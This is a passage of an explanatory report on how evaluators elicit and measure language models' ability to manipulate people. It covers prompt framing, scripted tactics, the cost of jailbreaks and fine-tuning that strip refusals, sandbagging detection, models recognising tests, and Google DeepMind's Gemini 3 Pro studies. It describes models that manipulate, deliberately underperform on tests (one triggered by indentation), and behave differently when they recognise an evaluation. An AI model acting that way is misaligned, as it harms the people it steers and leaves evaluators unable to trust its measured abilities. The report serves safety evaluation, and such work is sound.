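- In a bargaining game, two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens according to the values they state, which may be false.
- In a debate, the model argues the false side of a factual claim before three AI jurors.
- As a salesperson, it answers a buyer's questions about a product that may have serious defects.
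- On a committee, it rates candidates while secretly connected to one of them.
- In an inbox, it sorts a manager's email after a hidden instruction to play down messages on a certain subject, such as billing complaints.

The researchers varied the framing across five levels: they forbade manipulation, encouraged cooperation or fairness, gave no guidance, appealed to self-interest, or explicitly permitted manipulation. They also varied how much the model stood to gain and how hard the task was.

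Framing had a large effect on some tasks. In the village game, Grok 4 kept none of its tokens when the prompt forbade manipulation and 96% of them when the prompt allowed it. In the sales task, framing mattered much less than the quality of the product. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its tokens in the village game when the prompt allowed manipulation, but it gave misleading or false answers only 19% of the time in the sales task.

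More pressure did not always produce more manipulation. GPT-5.5 suppressed a few of the manager's emails when the prompt appealed to the company's priorities, but none when the prompt openly permitted suppressing them. The difference was only about 6 percentage points, but it suggests that naming the behaviour can make some models more careful. An evaluator who tests only the most explicit instruction could miss manipulation that a vaguer one would elicit.

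#### Whether rankings carry over

Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models on each of the first five tasks by how much they manipulated when they had permission, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models came in the same order on two tasks, and −1 means that the order was reversed. The correlation averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of tasks. It was negative for four pairs and no higher than 0.55 for any pair. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales task.

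With only six models, each correlation is very rough. The average is more convincing, and it gives little support to the idea that each model has a general tendency to manipulate. Some of the disagreement between rankings may arise because the tasks measure quite different things. Keeping tokens in a public-goods game is selfish but need not involve manipulation, and the debate score depends on how far the jurors move, which is closer to efficacy than propensity.

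The researchers suggest that framing and incentives mattered most when the model could manipulate through what it did or promised to do, as in bargaining, and that difficulty mattered most when it had to misrepresent facts, as in sales. They had found this pattern in five tasks and predicted the result of the sixth, the inbox, before running it. As predicted, framing mattered more in the inbox task, with about six times the effect of difficulty. Six tasks is a small sample, and none involved a human target.

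To check whether wording mattered, the researchers wrote two more versions of each framing for the bargaining and sales tasks, keeping the meaning the same. The strength of the framing effect varied by a factor of only about 1.2. Rewording an instruction therefore seems fairly safe, but adding or removing content can change the result, as with the two sentences in APE.

#### Telling the model that its score matters

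Dassanayake and colleagues want evidence that a model fails even when it is "properly incentivised". One way to provide the incentive is to state it in the prompt, for example by telling the model that its performance is measured only by how far the jurors move. Zaman and colleagues found that such statements had little effect on average in the village, debate, sales and inbox tasks, but that a numerical penalty for lying in the bargaining game strongly affected every model except Llama. They conclude that merely stating an incentive does not change behaviour.

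That conclusion is too strong for their data. In the inbox task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated incentive about as much as they did to the framing. The researchers group the committee task with bargaining, as tasks with the incentive built into their structure. But in their appendix they describe the committee's incentive as purely verbal, and the models clearly responded to it. A safer reading is that stated incentives work on some models in some tasks. An evaluator can easily include one but shouldn't treat it as proof that the model tried its best.

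### Dictating the techniques

If a model seems to be holding back, an evaluator may want to give it a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt, flattery and false urgency. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps. In the study, 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to a neutral assistant, some to an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and some to an assistant with the same aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

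Adding the tactics to the hidden aim had no measurable effect on how often participants moved to a harmful option. In the financial decisions, about 61% of choices moved to a harmful option with the hidden aim alone and 60% with the tactics added. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 41.5%, compared with 12.8% for the neutral assistant. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants whose assistant used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. The decisions had no real consequences, and the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest difference.

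Models don't seem to need a list of manipulation techniques. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), AI agents instructed to lead simulated users to worse decisions used flattery, reassurance and induced anxiety. Agents that could plan beforehand used subtler methods. Similarly, in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, simply telling a model to be persuasive worked better than several strategies from psychology.

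Giving the model a list of tactics also changes what the test measures. If an evaluator tells a model to use guilt and a grader then finds guilt in 90% of the transcripts, the figure mostly shows that the model follows instructions. It doesn't estimate how often the model would use guilt without being told to, so it isn't evidence about the model's propensity in ordinary use.

The effect on people is informative, but it depends on both the model and the script. A clumsy script may make a skilled model less persuasive than it would be without one, and a good script may make a weak model more persuasive. The model in Sabour and colleagues' study still had some choice of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, it tried to make the participant feel good in 45.8% of its messages and used guilt in only 5.1%, so the results are mainly about the pleasant tactics on the list.

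Evaluators still have good reasons to tell the model which techniques to use. A criminal gang with a manual would do the same, and arguing that a model is incapable of any type of manipulation requires evidence about each type, including those the model rarely chooses. It makes sense to add a separate condition in which the model is given only the goal, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro, and to treat the larger of the two effects as the better lower limit on the model's ability.

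### What a jailbreak costs

When no ordinary instruction works, the evaluator can use a jailbreak. Jailbreaks can greatly increase how often the model attempts the task, but it may then perform worse than it could have without one.

The clearest measurements of this loss come from subjects with right answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took harmless questions in mathematics and biology and made models refuse them, either with an instruction or by fine-tuning. They also reworded mathematics problems so that a model's existing safety training would reject them. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the accuracy of the answers with the model's original accuracy. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

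tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. One Llama model originally got 93.9% of school mathematics problems right. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91%, meaning that only about 8% of the model's answers were still correct. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the model still had the ability.

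How often a jailbreak got past refusals did not predict how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%. An evaluator who picks the jailbreak that gets the most answers may therefore pick one that makes the model perform much worse.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones, but newer evidence from Anthropic contradicts this for more recent models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak against Anthropic's deployed safeguards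 reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Longer and more complicated jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more.

These figures are probably too low for an evaluator who uses a single prompt, because the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question for each jailbreak and kept the best result. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. Losses were also larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the question set that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the set that depended least. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average.

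Nobody seems to have measured the jailbreak tax on manipulation directly. If a model could move people by 10 points with no jailbreak, a tax of 7.7% would reduce the measured effect to about 9.2 points, one of 33.1% to about 6.7, and one of 40% to 6. Manipulation in conversation may have more in common with the long task than with a multiple-choice question, because the model has to stay consistent over many turns and respond to what the other person says. It also has to sound natural, which none of these tests measured.

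The closest thing to a measurement on people combines a jailbreak with additional training. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful requests containing a jailbreak, paired with compliant answers. Its attempt rates on the five kinds of clearly harmful act rose from 48–91% to 93–100%. They warn that this method can change a model's style and leave it willing to argue for anything but much less persuasive, especially if the training answers come from a weaker model. They used a modified version meant to avoid this problem.

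Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that the problem is avoidable. A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed by similar training raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points, compared with 11.9 for the standard version, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions complied in 97% of conversations, so the training had few refusals to remove, and any loss of persuasive skill should have lowered the score. A jailbreak that works through the prompt alone might do worse, because the model has to process it during the conversation.

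The importance of the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when jailbroken, depends on what the evaluation is meant to show. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to run a scam also gets a less capable model, so a test with the same jailbreak gives a fair idea of what that person could achieve. That estimate will soon be out of date if a better jailbreak appears, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. A misaligned model would need no jailbreak to act on its own goal, so in a test of that threat all of the lost capability is measurement error, and it makes the model look safer than it is.

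## Checking that the model tried and kept its abilities

Each elicitation method can fail without any obvious error. Before treating a score as evidence of ability, an evaluator has to check whether the model attempted the task and whether the method left it able to do the task well. Reading the transcripts is the easiest check, so it makes sense to start there.

### Scoring the transcripts

Kowal and colleagues' test scores transcripts in two steps. One model checks for refusals. Another reads the whole conversation but classifies only the latest message, as either an attempt or no attempt. Scoring each message separately is useful because a model that argues for two turns and then apologises would otherwise count as having tried throughout.

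An automated grader needs checking against people, who should first agree on how to treat borderline cases, as the human judges in this study did in a practice round. The grader's 84% agreement with them sounds high, but two graders who guessed would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader's kappa was 0.66, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%. Its agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

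The sample also has to contain enough failures. On harmless facts, the models in the study produced 2,970 attempts and 45 non-attempts, so a grader that labelled every message an attempt would have been right more than 98% of the time while missing every failure. The researchers therefore picked a more balanced sample. The human labellers agreed with one another only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.57), and hardly at all on harmless facts (0.15). When people disagree that much, the definition of an attempt needs refining before anyone can measure the grader's accuracy.

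Akbulut and colleagues used a grader to spot eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They checked it against 5,401 crowd-worker annotations and further expert labels, using 499 messages from 271 conversations. Because they had validated it only on conversations about public policy, they did not use it to score their finance and health studies. An evaluator who alters a model should be equally careful, since a grader validated on the released model's messages may misclassify messages in the altered model's style.

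Weak effort is the hardest thing to score, because automated graders can't reliably tell a half-hearted attempt from a full one. It is easier to count features that tend to go with effort, such as length, factual claims, hedges and replies to objections, and compare the counts with those for the same model's arguments for something harmless. Participants' ratings can also help. In the health study, participants rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than those in the other two domains did, and the researchers suspect that the model's safety training on health topics was partly responsible.

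### Looking for damage

If the transcripts show real attempts, the next step is to compare the altered and released models on harmless tasks. When the task is persuasion, such as a charity appeal, the comparison has to measure the effect on people. Nearly every model will argue for a harmless claim, so the attempt rate would show no difference.

Unfortunately, persuasion is expensive to measure precisely. Suppose changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

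*n* = 2 × 20² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² ≈ 1,570 people

With 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, and 8 points is nearly as large as the effect champion debaters had in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the model kept its abilities.

General-ability tests are much cheaper, but the choice of test matters. Zhu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 1 percentage point on a set of hazardous-biology questions and by 25 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Jailbreaks damage reasoning more than recall, so a factual quiz could miss the loss of ability, and a long task that requires planning is a better control for a manipulative conversation.

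The unaltered model's score can also be too low. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse under the standard set-up than Anthropic had reported, so the researchers added runs at maximum reasoning effort. Evaluators who compare the released model's results with the developer's published ones can catch a faulty set-up before attributing low scores to the elicitation.

A short test can reveal that a provider has changed the model partway through a study. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), 40 questions distinguished 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models.

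### Comparing the routes

If a helpful-only version, a further-trained version and a jailbroken version of a model all have about the same effect on people per attempt, and none has lost much performance on harmless tasks, their agreement supports the estimate of the model's ability to manipulate. The versions tend to fail for different reasons: coldness in the helpful-only model, memorised scripts in the further-trained one, and confusion in the jailbroken one. These different defects would be unlikely to produce the same score.

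Differences between the three versions' results can suggest what went wrong. If the jailbroken model does better than the helpful-only one, the helpful-only version may be damaged or come from an earlier stage of training. If the further-trained model does much better than both, either the extra training taught it something new or the other two methods failed to bring out an ability it already had.

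The highest score is the natural choice for a lower limit on ability, but it is usually a little too high, because random error helps determine which of several estimates comes out highest. If three routes have the same true effect and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Repeating the highest-scoring route with new participants gives an estimate without this bias.

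Routes can also agree because they all miss the same problem. Compliance training and jailbreaks both work mainly by overcoming refusals, so a model that holds back without refusing, like the two sandbagging models that Taylor and colleagues studied, could keep doing so under either. The researchers also warn that a developer who trains away only explicit refusals might accidentally teach a model to underperform in less visible ways. The routes can also share weaknesses in the test itself if they all use the same steering prompt, kind of participant and grader.

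Extra routes provide much less protection when they can fail for the same reason. If three routes each had an independent 20% chance of missing an ability, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if half of that 20% came from a cause common to all three, they would all miss it at least 10% of the time.

### Why manipulation is a special case

Sandbagging is the problem evaluators worry most about missing, and Dassanayake and colleagues argue that it is especially serious in manipulation evaluations because deceiving evaluators about an ability is itself a form of manipulation. A misaligned model that was very good at manipulation would also be good at appearing harmless, whereas skill at biology does little to help a model hide that skill. A low score could therefore mean either that the model is poor at manipulation or that it is good enough to hide its ability.

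The argument may understate the problem, because holding back in a conversation takes little skill. A model that sandbags on mathematics has to give wrong answers, which someone may find suspicious. In a manipulation test, it only has to be a little less persuasive, and evaluators have no answer key to check its replies against.

Current models may rarely sandbag. Bloom and Taylor report in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that the AI Security Institute found no overt signs of sandbagging in its recent testing runs. This is only modest reassurance, because overt signs are the easiest to find. Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 did sandbag, but in a test whose prompt gave it a reason to.

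### Whether the model recognises the test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each company did best, so models released since then can probably do better.

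A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues point out that searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it notices, because it may notice without mentioning it. They cite a study in which models without a reasoning stage mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time. A manipulation test is probably easy to recognise, since few real customers write a system prompt telling a chatbot to exploit a stranger's guilt.

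The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites findings that awareness often went with safer behaviour, and that models that had learned about evaluations during training may have acted more safely without mentioning a test. In a manipulation test, safer behaviour means a lower score. At least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

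### Comparing behaviour across contexts

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest looking for sandbagging by checking whether performance changes with the setting, from business meetings to casual chat, and with signs that someone is monitoring the model. They expect a sandbagging model to have trouble underperforming by the same amount in every context.

*Same Question, Different Lies* applies this idea to the wording of questions. A model that doesn't know an answer should be wrong in much the same way however the question is phrased, but one that is pretending not to know has to choose how to be wrong each time, and its choices may not match. According to *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this kind of comparison caught 67% of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest results.

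A check with those rates is less useful when sandbagging is rare. If 2% of models sandbagged, the check would flag about 1.3% of all models correctly and 4.9% wrongly, so nearly four in five alarms would be false. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that the model sandbagged.

*Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model a reason to underperform on dangerous-capability evaluations, then presents a harmless task with and without a note calling it such an evaluation. An evaluator could adapt this design to manipulation by using a charity appeal as the task and, in one condition, adding a note that the results measure manipulative ability. If the model raised less money with the note, that would be good evidence that it holds back in tests. Finding no difference would not rule this out, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

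This method can miss a hidden trigger that doesn't depend on tone or setting. Oak, one of the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' study, underperformed on hacking tasks when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation, but performed normally when the indentation was two spaces.

Manipulation also differs from a quiz because people respond differently to the same approach, and models are better at some kinds of manipulation than others. A model that does well as a salesperson and badly as a colleague therefore isn't necessarily sandbagging. Paraphrasing the task while keeping the situation and participants as similar as possible gives a cleaner comparison.

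*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* looks instead for odd patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, and for a drop from the model's past performance. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of runs in which a prompt told the model to sandbag. Both checks require many questions of known difficulty. Manipulation tests lack these, but an evaluator could use the checks on the quizzes that support an indirect inability argument.

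### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights should normally make it worse. In a sandbagging model, they might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before they destroy the ability, so the score would rise. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding random noise in 100 increasing strengths, with five random draws, and calculating

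improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging models. Most of the sandbagging models had been instructed to answer badly, but Mistral Large was told to do its best and then read a developer's note saying that a high mathematics score would prevent its deployment. Noise raised its score by about half.

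The largest ratios are weaker evidence of recovered ability than they seem. A ratio of 10.29 is possible only if the original score was below 10%, and guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right. Noise that only replaced the model's deliberate wrong answers with random ones would therefore have more than doubled its score without recovering any knowledge.

The method did much worse on models trained to sandbag convincingly. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two sets of ratios overlapped too much to classify an individual model. Noise often helped the models even after the researchers had unlocked their full ability.

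Running the full procedure on people would require testing 500 altered models, or 50,000 people at 100 participants per model. Even then, if the noise had no real effect and beliefs varied as in the earlier calculation, the best of the 500 groups would be about 6 points above average by luck. An evaluator could screen noise levels on simulated listeners and test the best one on new human participants, but none of these studies has tried this. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

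### How detection methods fare in blind tests

Most of these results come from researchers who knew which models were sandbagging. The auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran for the AI Security Institute was a harder test because the investigators didn't know. Only two of the five models were sandbagging, and the team that built them had given some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

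In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They wrote that they were confident only Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes. They suspected all three harmless models. One of these was a small Llama model padded to look larger, so its ordinary weakness looked deliberate.

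Trying different prompts misled the investigators most. Besides the usual worked examples, they tested sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and many of these improved the harmless models as much as the sandbagging ones. Simple detectors of deception in the models' internal activity correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the investigators didn't trust them.

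In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. A single demonstration exposed Cedar, bringing the total to two correct out of five, still slightly worse than guessing. They ran out of time to try the demonstration that would probably have exposed Oak. The result may be too pessimistic for a model that sandbags of its own accord, because such a model may have to reason about when to underperform, and what it writes could reveal the sandbagging. But the game used only tests with right answers, and sandbagging on manipulation would probably have been harder to detect.

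Other blind tests have gone better. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. That game did not include harmless models designed to cause false alarms, and including them seems to make a large difference. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor examined an unmodified Llama model and correctly concluded only about half the time that it had no hidden behaviour.

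Asking the model directly has the same problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B model falsely answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about whether it had sandbagged, and a smaller Llama to 6 of 11, though three other open models never did. Anthropic trained models to recognise their own lies and got an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Some detectors learn to identify which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is honest. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* reports one that caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

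Taylor and colleagues conclude that, for now, developers should try to remove sandbagging by training on the tested task instead of relying on detection. For manipulation, that requires good demonstrations or a reliable way to reward success, and neither is easy to get. A model could also resist reward-based training by deliberately manipulating poorly, which would leave no successful attempts to reinforce.

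### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can talk people into revealing a password in a simulated office. Each route gets 500 conversations, and nobody in a control group of 500 reveals the password. The harmless task is arguing for a policy. The released model shifts people's views by 10 points, and the groups for this task are large enough to make a 4-point gap reliable. All these numbers are invented.

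| Route | Attempt rate | Success per attempt | Success per conversation | Harmless persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | 95% | 4.0% (19 of 475) | 3.8% | 6.0 points |
| Additional post-training | 99% | 9.1% (45 of 495) | 9.0% | 10.5 points |
| Jailbroken released model | 60% | 8.0% (24 of 300) | 4.8% | 9.5 points |

The helpful-only and jailbroken models have similar success rates per conversation, but for different reasons. The helpful-only model nearly always tries, but it has lost 40% of its persuasive effect on the harmless task, so its 4.0% success rate is probably too low. Correcting for that loss proportionally would give 6.7%, though nobody knows whether persuasion and manipulation skills decline together. The jailbroken model has kept its skill but refuses in many conversations.

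The trained and jailbroken models match better on success per attempt, with 95% intervals of about 7% to 12% and 5% to 12%. The evaluator may conclude that the released model, when jailbroken and trying, can get the password from roughly one in twelve people like these participants. An inability argument with a 0.1% threshold has clearly failed. A scammer who starts again after each refusal should expect a success rate close to the per-attempt rate.

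The evaluator cannot conclude that 9% is the model's limit. The trained model's normal score on harmless persuasion also doesn't prove that training taught it nothing, since it may have learned something specific to passwords. If all three routes had produced high attempt rates, normal scores on harmless persuasion and almost no successes, the remaining explanations would be real inability, sandbagging or another blind spot shared by all three.

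### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Many refusals | Refusal training is still active, or the model learned to refuse in pretraining | Try another route and report success per attempt |
| Attempts stop after a few turns | The model regrets complying, or the conversation drifts | Score every message and compare early turns with late ones |
| Arguments are short and hedged only on the manipulative task | The model is holding back without refusing | Train on a few good demonstrations and retest |
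| Harmless persuasion is weak too | The elicitation method damaged the model | Try a milder method and compare it with the released model |
| General tests are normal but people are unmoved | The model is cold or repetitive, or it really lacks the skill | Ask participants to rate it and add an instruction to be warm |
| One route scores far above the others | Training taught the ability, or the other routes left it hidden | Use fewer examples, an unseen task and a weaker model for comparison |
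| All routes score low | The model lacks the ability, or the routes share a blind spot | Change the prompt, participants and language, then test for sandbagging |
| The score drops when a note names the test | The model holds back when it recognises a test | Train on the tested task, then repeat with and without the note |
| The score rises when noise is added | Sandbagging, ordinary under-elicitation or luck | Repeat with new participants, then train on one demonstration |
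| The score is high only with simulated listeners | The model found a weakness in the simulation | Test it on people |

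## A worked case: testing Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind has published two sets of manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro. The first is in the safety report released with the model in November 2025. The second, from March 2026, covers many more people and includes the raw counts, so readers can check how much the elicitation achieved.

### The release test

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares the model with a set of critical capability levels, at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably cause extra harm on a severe scale. Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to warn it before a model reaches a level. Google calls the manipulation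 level exploratory and says it may change.

Google recruited 610 people in the UK for the test through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot, and 189 read flashcards that gave common arguments for or against a position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after. They could also donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

Google compared the groups using odds ratios. If a share *p* of a group changes its mind, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the chatbot group's odds divided by the flashcard group's. For example, if 40% of the chatbot group and 25% of the flashcard group change their minds, the odds are 0.67 and 0.33, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards, but it could still have influenced people, because the cards argue for a position too.

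Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google reports that the results were not near the alert threshold and concludes that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical level. Google doesn't publish the odds ratio that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't check how close the results came to it.

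### What Google did to elicit manipulation

Prompting is the only elicitation method Google describes for manipulation. Google told the model to persuade the user of a position and gave it a set of manipulative techniques it could use. For this part of the assessment, the report doesn't mention jailbreaks, additional post-training or a version of the model without refusal training. It also gives no attempt rate. Google may have tried other methods without reporting them, but readers can't count those as evidence.

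Gemini 3 Pro probably refused few requests to argue about ordinary policy, since it argued even for clearly harmful acts in most of Kowal and colleagues' trials at low reasoning effort. Outright refusals were therefore probably not the main problem, but the published results don't show how hard the model tried.

Google used heavier elicitation in the hacking tests in the same report. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Google also gave it tools that earlier models lacked, including web search. Google accepted that this made comparisons with those models less fair, saying that measuring the newest model accurately mattered more. An evaluator can't give a model 75 attempts at persuading the same person, because each conversation affects the next. But the evaluator could try many steering prompts on small groups and test the best one on a large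 group. The report describes only one adversarial condition.

Google also checked for sandbagging less thoroughly in the manipulation tests. It ran automated checks in every domain and found no sandbagging. For the tests of AI research and misalignment, staff also read transcripts and found some in which Gemini 3 Pro's output described its environment as artificial. The report mentions no similar reading of the manipulation transcripts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a later model, has a separate section on elicitation.

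### Nine larger studies

Akbulut and colleagues expanded the method to nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered three domains (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India).

In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented dietary supplements, typically a stronger one with more side effects and a gentler one. Each study then gave participants two chances to act. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group.

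The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, they read cards that favoured one side.
- Under non-explicit steering, they talked to a model with a hidden goal of moving them to one side. The prompt told the model not to make up information or deceive them.
- Under explicit steering, they talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

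In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The exact rates are uncertain because the automated grader was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. However, the same grader marked both conditions, and grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

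The effect on beliefs differed much less. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. A belief "flipped" if the participant started on the opposite side and ended on the side the model or cards favoured. It "strengthened" if the participant started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
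|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The two kinds of steering were compared on two measures of belief and two of action in each domain, making 12 comparisons. Nine showed no significant difference. The other three were all on measures of belief. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance and did better on both belief measures in health. Non-explicit steering in health strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

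Actions changed less than beliefs. In the policy studies, about 15% of participants donated under either kind of steering, compared with 12% after reading the cards, a difference that was not statistically significant. In finance, 62% of participants staked bonus money on their chosen strategy under explicit steering, 60% under non-explicit steering and 52% after reading the cards.

The cards were a strong control. In Hackenburg and colleagues' policy experiments, 24% to 34% of participants who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to a human persuader, compared with 48% after talking to an AI. Although the issues and participants were different, the policy cards did about as well as those human persuaders, and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the AI. An odds ratio measured against such cards will be smaller than one measured against an unrelated chat.

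Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the conditions, so the differences may reflect how readily participants responded to any argument, whether from a model or a card. They are still a reason for caution about the release test, whose participants were all in the UK.

### Visible manipulation is weak proof of elicitation

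In the policy studies, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues, but the share of beliefs that flipped rose by only about 3 percentage points. An evaluator who treats a sharp rise in cues as a sign that elicitation has worked could therefore be misled.

A small benefit from the cues is still possible. Explicit steering did at least slightly better in all 12 comparisons, but many of them involved the same people, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. With roughly 500 participants per group, the policy comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points in flipped beliefs, but it could easily have missed a gap of 3 points.

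Some techniques may also backfire. In Akbulut and colleagues' exploratory analysis, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and action. Attacks on an out-group and attempts to make participants doubt the people and institutions around them were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations. The model might have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and the poor result.

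The explicit prompt also differed from the non-explicit one in a second way: it listed techniques, but it also lacked the other prompt's rule against deception. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, asking GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it considerably less persuasive. If the rule had a similar effect on Gemini 3 Pro, part of the advantage of explicit steering came from not having the rule, and the techniques contributed even less. A fourth condition with a goal but neither the techniques nor the rule would separate the two effects.

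The explicit prompt was also not the strongest the researchers could write. They ran other conversations with simulated participants, where they could prompt the model more adversarially than was acceptable with real people. The share of replies with cues rose to 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. The researchers think the increase probably came from differences between simulated and real participants. The effect of the harshest prompts on real people remains unknown.

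The cue rate is therefore useful mainly as a check that the model didn't ignore the prompt. It would be better evidence of successful elicitation if the effect on people stopped rising as the evaluator tried stronger prompts and other elicitation methods.

### Why the model did worse on health

Compared with the cards, Gemini 3 Pro was least effective in health. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safeguards played a role. These may have made the model stick closely to the information in its prompt, making the conversation duller. If so, the test under-elicited the model's ability to manipulate people in this domain.

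Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Under non-explicit steering, they rated the model's knowledge of health at an average of 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy. The health rating rose to 3.3 under explicit steering, so the stronger prompt may have overcome some of the restraint.

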